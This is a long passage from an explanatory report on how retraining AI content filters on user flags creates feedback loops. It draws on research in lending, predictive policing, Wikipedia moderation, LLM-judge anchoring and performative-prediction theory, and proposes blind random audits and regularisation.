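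1. Fit: engineers train a model on the dataset *D*ₜ. The model gives each case *x* an estimated probability *p*ₜ(*x*) of a good outcome.
2. Predict: the system approves new cases whose probability is above a threshold *ρ* and rejects the rest.
3. Collect: the system observes the outcomes of the approved cases and adds them to the dataset, which becomes *D*ₜ₊₁.

The system *censors* cases of type *x* from round *t* onwards if every model from then on scores them at or below *ρ*. It then never observes an outcome for them. If one model rejects these cases, a later model might learn enough from similar cases to approve them, but this isn't guaranteed.

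A filter that has for years blocked instructions for making nerve gas may have been right every time, but the provider's data would look the same if it had been wrong.

Chien and colleagues simulated 12 rounds of lending with 100 new applicants each. One group made up 15% of the population, and the researchers removed all its good borrowers from the initial training data. The system then approved none of the group's applicants, while a system that started with representative data approved 58.6% of them.

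The lender would not have seen the problem in its own figures. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that the model scores a random good borrower above a random bad one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The system with censoring scored 0.795 on the data it had collected, but only 0.671 on an unbiased sample. The system without censoring scored 0.779 on its own data, so the lender would have thought the worse system was slightly better.

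A temporary change can also start the process. In another simulation, a single adjustment to the first model's approval criteria excluded the group from every later round. Similarly, if a provider adds a temporary block after a serious flag and retrains while it is in place, the block may become permanent.

One remedy is to approve some rejected cases at random. When the simulated lender did this for 1% of rejected applicants, it ended up approving 14.6% of the excluded group. Weighting the random approvals towards applicants with the lowest scores raised that share to 21.3%, because the model was most wrong about people it rejected with confidence. A provider should therefore review some of its filter's most confident blocks, not just the borderline ones.

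Random approval can be slow. If the group makes up 1% of rejected applicants, a lender that would otherwise reject 100 people per round and approves 1% of them at random will wait 100 rounds on average for a single example. A chatbot that blocks 100,000 responses a day would get ten examples a day at the same rates.

Chien and colleagues deliberately induced the censoring in simple artificial data. Their results show that it can persist unnoticed, but they don't show how often it happens in real systems.

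### Police discoveries and public reports

Users can still flag responses that the filter passes, and these flags might correct some of its errors. Research on predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to allocate patrols, suggests how far such reports can help. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes *discovered* incidents, which officers find where the software sends them, from *reported* incidents, which residents bring to the police.

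In their model, one officer visits one of two areas each day. The more incidents an area has on record, the more likely the officer is to go there, and any crime the officer discovers adds to that area's record. Suppose a visit has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. If the record contains only discovered incidents, the software eventually sends the officer to B almost every day, even though an officer patrolling in proportion to crime would spend 48% of days in A.

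Residents' reports reduce this distortion. With reports included, the long-run share *x* of visits to A solves

*w*(*d*_B − *d*_A)*x*² − [*w*(*d*_B − *d*_A) + *v*(*r*_A + *r*_B)]*x* + *vr*_A = 0.

Here *d*_A and *d*_B are the rates at which visits discover crimes, *r*_A and *r*_B are the rates at which residents report them, and *w* and *v* are the weights on discovered and reported incidents, where *w* + *v* = 1. The table gives some solutions, assuming that residents report crimes at the true rates.

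| Crime rates in A and B | Weight on reports | Share of visits A should get | Share A gets in the long run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% and 11% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| 10% and 11% | 10% | 48% | 38% |
| 10% and 11% | 50% | 48% | 46% |
| 5% and 15% | 50% | 25% | 18% |

Even a small weight on reports prevents the worst outcome, but an error remains, and it is larger when the areas differ more.

Ensign and colleagues remove the error by correcting for how often the officer visits each area. If 90% of visits are to A and 10% to B, the software discards 90% of the incidents found in A and 10% of those found in B. Alternatively, it can keep every incident and weight each one by the inverse of its area's visit rate, a technique from survey statistics called Horvitz–Thompson estimation. In simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, the corrected system appeared to settle near the true rates.

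For a chatbot, topics correspond to areas and flags correspond to residents' reports. Discovered incidents correspond to harmful responses that reviewers find because the filter gave them a high score. If reviewers mostly check topics the filter already scores highly, they will find most of their harmful examples there, and the next filter will score those topics even higher. Flags on other topics counteract this.

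The comparison with policing fails for blocked responses because users cannot flag a response they never saw, whereas residents can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. Users' flags can therefore reveal harmful responses that the filter missed, but not harmless ones that it blocked. An officer who visits also learns whether there was a crime to find, while a block records only how the filter classified the response.

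Flags also follow the true rate of harm much less closely than the model assumes crime reports follow crime, since false flags can outnumber correct ones. The correction works only if every area has some chance of a visit. Likewise, no weighting can make up for blocked responses that reviewers never see.

### Reviewers who see the filter's verdict

Reviewers' labels for blocked responses may not be independent if the reviewers can see what the filter decided. The best evidence from a working system comes from Wikipedia. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studies an algorithm that estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. The editing interface puts a coloured mark beside edits that score above certain thresholds, and volunteers then decide whether to revert (undo) them.

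The researchers used data from 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. They compared edits that scored just below a threshold with edits that scored just above it. The two groups should be nearly identical in quality, so the mark probably causes any sudden jump in reverts at the threshold. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design*. The table gives the estimated ranges for English Wikipedia.

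| Mark | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Maybe damaging" | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| "Likely damaging" | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| "Very likely damaging" | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81.0% |

The last row is less reliable, because bots in some editions automatically revert edits above that threshold.

These jumps may have occurred because the marks drew attention to bad edits that volunteers would otherwise have missed, not because they misled anyone. To check, the researchers counted how often a third person undid the revert. For edits by unregistered users, the share of reverts undone fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from about 3.1% to 2.8%. For registered users without a profile page, it did not detectably change. The marks therefore don't seem to have caused many reverts that other editors rejected, though this measure misses wrong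 reverts that nobody noticed.

The jumps would still matter if Wikipedia used reverts as training labels. Two nearly identical edits on either side of an arbitrary threshold would have a 6% and a 17% chance of being labeled "damaging", and a new model trained on those labels would partly learn the old model's threshold. The algorithm's developers instead collected labels from volunteers, using an interface that hid information about each edit's author. They also assumed that some edits by established editors were harmless.

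On Wikipedia, a mark can affect both which edits people look at and how they judge them. An experiment can isolate the effect on judgment by giving everyone the same items. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations on topics such as vaccination. Without suggestions, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. Showing annotators GPT-4's suggestions raised the overlap to between 81% and 87% but did not make them work faster.

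The researchers then graded the same GPT-4 answers against both sets of labels. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.47 with the independent labels and 0.79 with the assisted ones. A provider could similarly overestimate its filter's accuracy if it tests the filter on verdicts from reviewers who saw the filter's decision. The effect may be smaller for many kinds of harm, because they are less open to interpretation than themes.

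Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers' share fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

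However, people do not always defer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and military cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that over-reliance on automated output appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A provider can measure the effect on its own reviewers by showing them the filter's verdict on a random half of the cases and comparing their labels with those for the other half.

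#### When the reviewer is a model

Language models can also defer to earlier verdicts. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score texts, sometimes showing them a low score from a supposed earlier review. Seven gave lower scores on average when they saw the low score, although the researchers had picked it at random. Neither a warning to ignore the earlier review nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall effect on scores. In a separate test on company data with human labels, showing a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of error corrections and changed about 10% of correct judgments to the wrong label.

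A false "safe" verdict may do more damage than a false alarm. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had models look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of them false. False assurances that the code contained a necessary check lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. If models treat harm reports similarly, telling them that the filter passed a response might lead them to overlook harm that the filter missed.

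Liu and Gao got better results by having a model check each of the tool's claims in a separate step, then showing the auditing model which claims were false. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances, but a second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant. Hiding the verdict is simpler. The annotation project *WhoSaidIt* (2026) shows annotators a model's answers only after they have made their own judgments, so they can still use those answers to catch something they overlooked.

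### Drawing an audit sample

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, point out that this kind of loop exists only if the system's decision determines which labelled cases enter the training data. An *audit sample* breaks the link, because reviewers judge randomly chosen outputs whatever the filter or the users did with them. A provider could draw one as follows:

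1. Store the responses that the filter blocks as well as those it passes. If the filter stopped a prompt before the generator could respond, have the generator write a response that only reviewers will see.
2. Sort the responses into four groups: blocked with a complaint from the user, blocked without one, passed and flagged, and passed without a flag.
3. Draw responses at random from each group, and record each one's chance of selection.
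4. Mix them into one queue for blind review, with the filter's verdict and score hidden as well as any flag or complaint.
5. Weight each verdict by one divided by the response's chance of selection, as Pinterest does with its daily samples.

In this invented example, reviewers check 1,000 of a million responses.

| Group | Responses | Reviewed | Judged harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
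| Blocked, complaint | 500 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Blocked, no complaint | 9,500 | 100 | 60 | 95 | 5,700 |
| Passed, flagged | 700 | 100 | 30 | 7 | 210 |
| Passed, no flag | 989,300 | 700 | 7 | 1,413 | 9,893 |

Reviewers judged 107 of the 1,000 responses harmful, or 10.7%, but the weighted estimate for all responses is 15,853 in a million, or 1.6%. The provider can also estimate that 57.5% of the filter's blocks were correct and that the filter caught 36% of harmful responses, neither of which it could have learned from flags alone.

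The estimate in the last row is the least certain because it rests on only seven harmful responses. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 4,000 to 20,000. Each harmless response that a reviewer mistakenly judges harmful in that row also adds 1,413 to the estimate. A second independent review of every response judged harmful in that row would take little work and would remove most of these errors. Engineers may also want to limit very large weights when training on the sample, so that a single wrong label doesn't have too much influence, but keep the full weights for measurement.

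#### Auditing one blocked subject

A provider can also check a single subject, such as fasting. If reviewers judge ten randomly chosen blocked responses a day for 30 days, they will have 300 verdicts. Suppose 5% of the blocked responses are really harmful. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 300) ≈ 0.025,

so the estimate will usually fall within about 2.5 percentage points of the truth. That is precise enough to show that most of the blocks are wrong. The margin depends on how many responses reviewers check, not on how many the filter blocks, so it would be nearly the same for 1,000 blocks a day as for 100,000. A single day's sample would tell the provider little, because there is a 60% chance that it would contain no harmful responses at all. Halving the margin would take four times as many reviews.

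This calculation assumes that reviewers are always right. The reviewer in an earlier example recognised 90% of harmful responses and misjudged 5% of harmless ones. That reviewer would call 9.25% of these responses harmful (4.5% correctly and 4.75% wrongly), nearly twice the true share. More reviews would not correct this overestimate.

If experts recheck enough cases to establish the two error rates, the provider can correct the estimate. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the observed share, then divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate: (9.25% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 5%. The correction widens the margin of error to about 3.9 percentage points, even if the provider knows the error rates exactly.

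Even with this estimate, engineers have to decide whether to keep the block, because 15 dangerous fasting plans in 300 responses may be too many to allow. The audit also gives them about 285 harmless examples and 15 harmful ones, which they can use to start training a filter that tells the two apart.

### What the audit costs

Lenders can learn whether rejected applicants would repay only by lending to some of them. Chien and colleagues warn that these loans can harm people who default on them, including by damaging their credit. But an AI provider can audit a random sample of blocked responses without showing users more harmful text.

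The audit takes reviewers' time, and some of what they read will be disturbing. It also intrudes on users' privacy, because random sampling can show a stranger a private conversation that the user never chose to flag. The provider can reduce the intrusion by masking personal details, showing reviewers only as much of the conversation as they need, and deleting the stored text soon afterwards.

Asking for permission first would respect users more, but people who agree may have different conversations from those who refuse. Someone who asks about an eating disorder may be especially likely to refuse, so the audit could miss some of the fasting responses that matter most. The provider could compare how often the filter blocks each group's responses, which it can do without anyone reading them. If the rates differ greatly, the provider should not assume the audit's results apply to the people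 who refused.

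## Predicting where repeated retraining settles

An audit measures a filter's errors at one moment, but a provider that keeps retraining on flags also needs to know whether those errors will grow, shrink or swing back and forth. *Performative prediction*, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they predict, can predict this under some assumptions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defined the field's main concepts and proved conditions under which repeated retraining settles.

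*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would change the economy and so make the forecast wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose every forecast between 0 and 1 leads to an outcome between 0 and 1, and a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. A graph of the outcome against the forecast then has to meet the diagonal line where the two are equal. The forecast at that point is still correct after publication.

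### Stable and optimal models

Let *θ* stand for all the adjustable numbers in a filter. The *distribution map* *D*(*θ*) gives the data that the provider will collect if it deploys that filter, including which outputs users see and which they flag. Perdomo and colleagues model retraining as *repeated risk minimisation*. In each round, engineers choose the filter with the lowest average error *ℓ* on the data that the previous filter produced:

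*θ*ₜ₊₁ = argmin over *θ* of E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], where *z* comes from *D*(*θ*ₜ).

A filter is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data its deployment produces returns the same filter. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error of any filter when each is tested on the data its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 60%, plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 63.3% is stable, because it makes the chance of heads 63.3%. A forecast of 70% raises the chance to only 65%, so it is wrong by five points, but its average squared error is slightly lower because it makes the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by changing the outcome *steering*, as opposed to learning.

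A provider can check for stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether the filter changes. Optimality is harder to check, because current data generally can't show how a different filter would perform once users had reacted to it.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity *ε* limits how strongly the filter affects the data. If two filters are a distance *d* apart, their data are at most *εd* apart. The distance between datasets depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.
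- The strong convexity *γ* describes how sharply the error curves upwards. Its slope rises by at least *γ* for each unit of distance between filters.
- The smoothness *M* limits how much a change in the data can tilt the error curve. Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope by at most *M*.

If *ε* is less than *γ*/*M*, there is exactly one stable filter, and repeated risk minimisation converges to it from any starting point.

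Two filters a distance *d* apart produce data that differ by at most *εd*, so the slopes of their error curves differ by at most *Mεd*. Each slope rises by at least *γ* per unit, so the lowest points of the two curves are at most *εMd*/*γ* apart. Retraining moves each filter to the lowest point of its curve. If *εM*/*γ* is less than 1, every round therefore multiplies the distance between the filters by at most that ratio, and they converge to the same point.

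Convergence can still be slow. If *εM*/*γ* is 0.5, ten rounds remove more than 99.9% of the initial distance from the stable filter. If it is 0.95, it can take 90 rounds to remove 99%, or seven and a half years of monthly retraining. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes this slowdown near the limit.

Retraining may not converge if any of the three conditions fails. For example, if the error is a straight line instead of a curve, the best model is always at one end of the allowed range. Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which retraining then jumps between the two ends forever, however weakly the model affects the data. When *ε* is above its limit, it can be infeasible to find a stable model even by other methods. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that the general problem is as hard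 as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known.

### Flags with a persistent component

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gets further with strong feedback by assuming that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. For flags on one type of content, let *f* be the filter's current score and let the expected flag rate be

*s* + *bf*.

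Here *s* is the *persistent component*, the part of the flag rate that stays the same whichever filter is running. The *feedback coefficient* *b* describes how strongly the current score moves the next round's flag rate. (Hardt writes *β* for *b*, while Perdomo and colleagues use *β* for the smoothness *M*.)

Suppose the provider uses flags directly as labels, with *y* = 1 for a flagged output and 0 for an unflagged one, and chooses the score that minimises the average of (*f* − *y*)². The best score is the average of *y*, which is the flag rate. Retraining therefore gives

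*f*(next) = *s* + *bf*.

A stable score *f*\* must satisfy *f*\* = *s* + *bf*\*, so *f*\* = *s*/(1 − *b*). Subtracting the first equation from the update rule *f*(next) = *s* + *bf* gives *f*(next) − *f*\* = *b*(*f* − *f*\*). Each round multiplies the distance from the stable score by *b*, so the scores converge when *b* is between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem gives the same bound on *b* here, because *γ* and *M* both equal 2 and *ε* equals |*b*|. Cross-entropy, the error that filters usually minimise, is also lowest when the score equals the flag rate, so it produces the same sequence of scores.

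The table shows three invented examples.

| Example | *s* | *b* | Scores in successive rounds | End point |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Cautions | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.175, 0.188 | 0.20 |
| Blocking | 0.20 | −0.8 | 0.20, 0.04, 0.168, 0.066 | 0.11 |
| Cautions with a lasting campaign | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.275, 0.288 | 0.30 |

In the cautions example, the chatbot shows a safety caution beside a fraction *f* of responses, where *f* is the filter's score. Users flag 10% of responses without a caution and 60% of those with one, so the overall flag rate is 0.10 + 0.5*f*. More flags raise the score, which leads to more cautions and more flags, but each increase is half the size of the one before. Reviewers who see the filter's score could create the same positive feedback if a high score makes them more likely to confirm a flag.

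In the blocking example, users would flag 20% of responses if they saw all of them. The filter blocks a share equal to four times its score, *f*, and the provider records blocked responses as unflagged. The flag rate is then 0.2 × (1 − 4*f*), or 0.2 − 0.8*f*. At a score of 0.20, the filter blocks 80% of responses and the flag rate falls to 4%, so the next version blocks only 16%. The flag rate then rises to about 17%, and the version after that blocks 67%. The swings shrink towards a block rate of 44%, but until then users get much stricter filtering from some versions than from others.

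The campaign example starts from the stable score in the cautions example, and attackers then add five percentage points to the flag rate in every round. The score eventually rises by 0.10, twice what the attackers added, because their flags lead to more cautions, which lead to more flags from other users. In general, a lasting change in *s* moves the end point by 1/(1 − *b*) times the size of that change. The multiplier would be ten at *b* = 0.9, but it is 0.56 at *b* = −0.8, so blocking would partly offset a campaign of the same size.

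A campaign that lasts one round has no permanent effect in this model. It would raise the score from 0.20 to 0.25, and the score would then fall to 0.225, 0.2125 and so on towards 0.20. Attackers who want a lasting change therefore have to keep filing reports, as some of the networks Meta removed did.

These flag rates are much higher than real ones, to keep the arithmetic simple. Dividing *s* and every score by 100 would leave *b* and the pattern unchanged.

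How the provider records blocked responses also affects *b*. If it recorded them as harmful instead of unflagged, the share of harmful labels in the blocking example would be 4*f* + 0.2(1 − 4*f*), or 0.2 + 3.2*f*. The feedback coefficient would change from −0.8 to 3.2 even though users did nothing differently. After one round the score would reach 0.84, and the filter would block everything. Leaving blocked responses out of the data would make *b* zero if the filter blocked at random. Real filters don't block at random, so the missing labels would bias the data in another way.

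### Controlling strong feedback

Engineers can limit strong feedback through *regularisation*, a penalty that discourages large scores. In Hardt's version, they minimise the average of (*f* − *y*)² + *δf*², where *δ* sets the strength of the penalty. If *m* is the current flag rate, setting the slope to zero gives 2(*f* − *m*) + 2*δf* = 0, so *f* = *m*/(1 + *δ*). Each round then gives

*f*(next) = (*s* + *bf*) / (1 + *δ*).

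The scores converge to *s*/(1 + *δ* − *b*) whenever *b* is between −(1 + *δ*) and 1 + *δ*, so a large enough penalty *δ* makes them converge for any amount of feedback *b*.

For example, suppose *s* is 0.10 and *b* is 1.5. Without a penalty, the scores run 0.10, 0.25, 0.475 and 0.81, then reach the maximum of 1. With *δ* = 1, they run 0.10, 0.125, 0.144 and 0.158, and settle at 0.20. But the penalty stabilises the score by making it too low. Users then flag 40% of the responses, twice what the filter predicts.

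Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives, not their absolute levels. If every content type has the same *b*, each final score is its *s* multiplied by the same number, so the content with the highest persistent flag rate also gets the highest score. But a filter that blocks everything above a fixed threshold depends on the absolute levels, so its operator would have to choose a new threshold whenever *δ* changed.

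The ranking can also change if *b* differs between content types. Without a penalty, a type with *s* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.2 settles at 0.125, while one with *s* = 0.06 and *b* = 0.6 settles higher, at 0.15, despite less persistent flagging. This could happen if cautions on medical advice prompted many more flags than cautions on crude jokes did.

Another method rescales all the scores to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the right proportions between content types however strong the positive feedback, provided it is equally strong for every type. If the model's influence is nine times as strong as the persistent component, a measure of the remaining error shrinks by at least a tenth per round.

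Engineers can also penalise changes from the previous filter, which Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, study as a way to slow retraining down. If *λ* is the strength of this penalty, each round gives

*f*(next) = (*s* + *bf* + *λf*) / (1 + *λ*).

This leaves the stable score at *s*/(1 − *b*), so the filter's prediction still matches the flag rate. In the blocking example, *λ* = 0.8 would take the score from 0.20 to 0.11 in one round and remove the swings. It would not help when *b* is greater than 1, because the scores would still move away from the stable point, though more slowly.

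### Why a stable filter can be wrong

These calculations hold whether or not *s* measures harm. Retraining recovers whatever persists in the flags, and prejudice or an ongoing flagging campaign can persist as harm can. This is an inference from Hardt's theorem, not a claim he makes about harm reports. He describes clicks that depend 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on an item's quality, and argues that repeated retraining eventually settles on quality. If the persistent 10% were dislike of a minority's dialect, the same process would settle on that dislike.

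Suppose users persistently flag 10% of the uses of a coded insult because it is harmful, and 10% of harmless dialect speech because they dislike it. With *b* = 0.5, both scores settle at 0.20. Further retraining on flags cannot separate the insult from the dialect, and the provider would see a filter that predicts its flags correctly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data collected under a stable model do not challenge it, although a better model may exist.

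A steady, coordinated campaign can even make retraining converge faster. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study data in which a share *α* comes from a source that the model does not affect, and the rest depends on the model. If the outside source stays the same, it weakens the feedback, because only a share 1 − *α* of the data changes with the model. They note that earlier research found the same effect when the fixed source was a coordinated group. A provider that treats fast convergence as a sign of good data could therefore trust its data more because of an attack.

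Audit labels can fill the same stabilising role and also correct the end point. Suppose a share *α* of the training weight comes from blind review of random outputs, including blocked ones, and reviewers judge a share *h* of a content type harmful. Combining Lee and Zrnic's mixture with the flag model gives an end point of

[*αh* + (1 − *α*)*s*] / [1 − (1 − *α*)*b*].

The table applies this to the insult, assuming reviewers judge all of it harmful, and to the dialect speech, assuming they judge none of it harmful.

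| Share of weight on audit labels | Final score for the insult | Final score for the dialect speech |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The improvement depends entirely on the reviewers. If they share the prejudice against the dialect, their labels will make it more persistent.

The mix of human and automated labels also matters when a filter labels some of its own training data. Hardt studies a language model trained on fresh text mixed with text from its predecessor, but the same mathematics applies to harm labels. If the provider discards old data each round and trains on 10% fresh human labels and 90% labels from the current model, the initial error shrinks by a tenth per round and halves in about seven rounds. If the provider keeps all the old data and adds new labels in the same proportions, the error eventually falls in proportion to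 *t*^(−0.1), where *t* is the number of rounds. Halving it then takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed, so a provider that keeps adding to one large dataset may preserve an early mistake for years. The result for accumulated data assumes that every batch covers the same mix of content, whereas the result for discarded data allows the mix to change between rounds, as long as every type of content still appears.

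### Estimating the feedback coefficient

In Hardt's model, a provider can calculate *b* from the scores of three successive filters. In the cautions example, the scores rise from 0.10 to 0.15 and then to 0.175, so the changes are 0.05 and 0.025. Each change is *b* times the one before, so *b* = 0.025/0.05 = 0.5. The persistent component is then 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10, and the stable score is 0.10/(1 − 0.5) = 0.20. The provider could calculate this stable score after two rounds of retraining, before the scores reach it. If it used a penalty *δ*, it would have to multiply the ratio of the changes by 1 + *δ* to get *b*.

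The method fails if reporters change their behaviour between rounds. Suppose a campaign adds 0.05 to *s* after the second filter comes out. The third score is then 0.225 instead of 0.175, and the estimate of *b* becomes 0.075/0.05 = 1.5. The provider would think it had runaway feedback, although *b* was still 0.5. If ordinary users instead became less willing to report and *s* fell by 0.02, the estimate would be 0.1. Hardt shows that changes in *s* and in *b* both affect the difference between scores, so the provider cannot separate them using one sequence of filters without further assumptions.

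Random variation can also distort the provider's estimate of *b*. If the provider measures each flag rate on 1,000 outputs, the 95% margin of error on *b* in this example is roughly 0.65, which makes the estimate almost useless. With 100,000 outputs, the margin is about 0.065. The margin grows as the scores settle, because the changes between rounds become small compared with the random variation. The best time to estimate *b* is therefore soon after a large change to the filter.

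A controlled experiment would be more reliable than comparing one month with the next. Lee and Zrnic analyse methods that vary the deployed model to learn how the data change in response. A provider could run two filters at once, each on a random half of its users. If the filters' scores for a content type were 0.10 and 0.20, and the flag rates were 15% and 20%, *b* would be 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. A campaign that raised both rates equally would not affect this estimate. Users in the two halves may still influence each other, for example by comparing responses online. A short experiment would also miss habits that take months to form.

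### Reporters who remember, adapt or plan

Users' reactions to a filter can also depend on their experience with earlier ones. For example, someone whose reports achieved nothing last year may not report a new problem this year. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) extends the theory to populations whose behaviour depends on the past in this way. Retraining is still guaranteed to converge to a stable filter and a stable population if *ε*(1 + *M*/*γ*) is less than 1. When *M* and *γ* are equal, this requires the sensitivity *ε* to be below ½, whereas the original theory requires it to be below 1.

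The flag model shows why memory makes convergence harder. Suppose the flag rate also includes *c* times the previous round's flag rate, perhaps because people copy reports they have heard about. The current score equals that previous rate, so the feedback coefficient is effectively *b* + *c*. In the cautions example, *c* = 0.3 would move the end point from 0.20 to 0.10/(1 − 0.8) = 0.50. If *b* and *c* were both 0.6, the scores would climb to the maximum, although they would settle with either effect alone. Brown and colleagues use an equivalent example to prove that their stricter condition is necessary.

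Brown and colleagues also consider groups that learn about a new model at different speeds. One group reacts to the current model, the next to the model from one round earlier, and so on. The provider can retrain every round or wait until all the groups have caught up. In a simulation of loan applicants with three groups, waiting needed fewer retrainings when applicants' responses were weak or moderate, but retraining every round always converged in less time. In the first ten rounds, at a moderate strength of response, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest with retraining every round, and 2.09% more with waiting. Neither approach clearly reduced the inequality.

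For a chatbot, the group that reacts fastest might be an organised campaign that tests each new filter within hours, while ordinary users take weeks to notice a change. Waiting to retrain would give ordinary users time to respond, but the campaign would exploit the unchanged filter in the meantime.

The stable point can move for reasons unrelated to the filter, such as a news story that makes users more alert to bad medical advice, or the provider releasing a new generator that produces less of it. Lee and Zrnic show that retraining can follow a stable point that moves slowly but may do badly when the point moves fast. In the cautions example, if *s* rose by 0.01 each round, the stable score would rise by 0.02, and the actual score would stay about 0.04 below it. If *s* jumped up one month and down the next, each new filter would be fitted to conditions that had already ended.

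Other reporters plan their actions around the filter. Economists usually model such people as weighing the benefit of a better outcome against what it takes to get it. Perdomo and colleagues show that *strategic classification*, in which people alter their details to get a better decision, is a special case of performative prediction. In their credit-scoring simulation, applicants change details such as the number of credit lines they have open. The chatbot equivalent is a user who rewords a prompt to get past the filter.

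False flags are different because they change the label instead of the text that the filter judges. Podimata's (2025) survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, covers only people who change their details and points to separate research on people who change labels. Podimata also notes that people seldom know the exact decision rule and differ in their ability to respond to it, which applies to reporters too. A campaign that stops once a topic is blocked would make *b* negative, since a higher score would reduce its flags, while a campaign that recruits more members after each success would make *b* positive.

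People who report may also react differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a worst case in which the people a model learns from seem to confirm its predictions, while the wider population contradicts them. For instance, frequent reporters might flag more when they see a caution, while most users learn to ignore cautions.

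### The gap between stable and optimal filters

Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on how far a stable model can be from an optimal one when the error is strongly convex and does not change too quickly with the data. This limit can be loose. In the cautions example, it guarantees only that the two scores are within 0.5 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points to worst cases where such conditions don't hold and a stable model has the highest possible error on its own data.

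When users flag a share *m* of outputs, a score *f* has an average squared error of *m*(1 − *m*) + (*m* − *f*)². The first term measures how unpredictable individual flags are, and the second measures how far the score is from the overall flag rate. Since *m* = *s* + *bf*, changing the score also changes the share users flag, which can reduce both terms. The table compares the stable and optimal scores in the two main examples.

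| Example | Filter | Score | Flag rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautions | Stable | 0.20 | 20% | 0.160 |
| Cautions | Optimal | 0 | 10% | 0.100 |
| Blocking | Stable | 0.11 | 11% | 0.099 |
| Blocking | Optimal | 0.23 | 1.5% | 0.062 |

With cautions, the optimal filter gives every response a score of zero and so shows no cautions. This reduces the number of flags and makes them easier to predict, even if many of the responses are harmful. With blocking, the optimal filter blocks 92% of responses, so users have few left to flag. Both filters achieve low error by influencing what users report rather than by recognising harm. A provider should be wary of methods said to reach performative optimality if their error is measured against flags.

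Kabra and Patel calculate the exact gap between the stable and optimal models for some simple shifts in data. If the model changes only the average of the data, the two models are the same. If it also changes how widely the data vary, the stable model's error is higher by a proportion *σ*²/(1 − *μ*)², where *σ* and *μ* measure the model's effects on the spread and the average. When both are 0.5, the stable model has twice the optimal error. Flags are closer to this second case, because changing the rate of a yes-or-no outcome also changes its variance.

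A suitable penalty can make retraining settle on the optimal model instead of the stable one, but choosing the penalty's strength requires knowing how the data respond to the model. Engineers might be able to estimate some of this information during retraining.

Kabra and Patel also identify a problem with small datasets. If each round uses the same number of examples, the filter never settles completely, because every round adds new sampling error. In the cautions example, with 1,000 outputs per round, the score would keep varying around 0.20 with a standard deviation of about 0.015. With *b* = 0.95 and similar random variation in the flags, the standard deviation would be about 0.04, because each error would take many rounds to fade. They show that using more examples over time, or steadily increasing the penalty on changes from the previous filter, removes this variation. But a filter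 that changes less and less will also respond slowly to a new kind of harm.

### Where real filters depart from the theory

#### Thresholds

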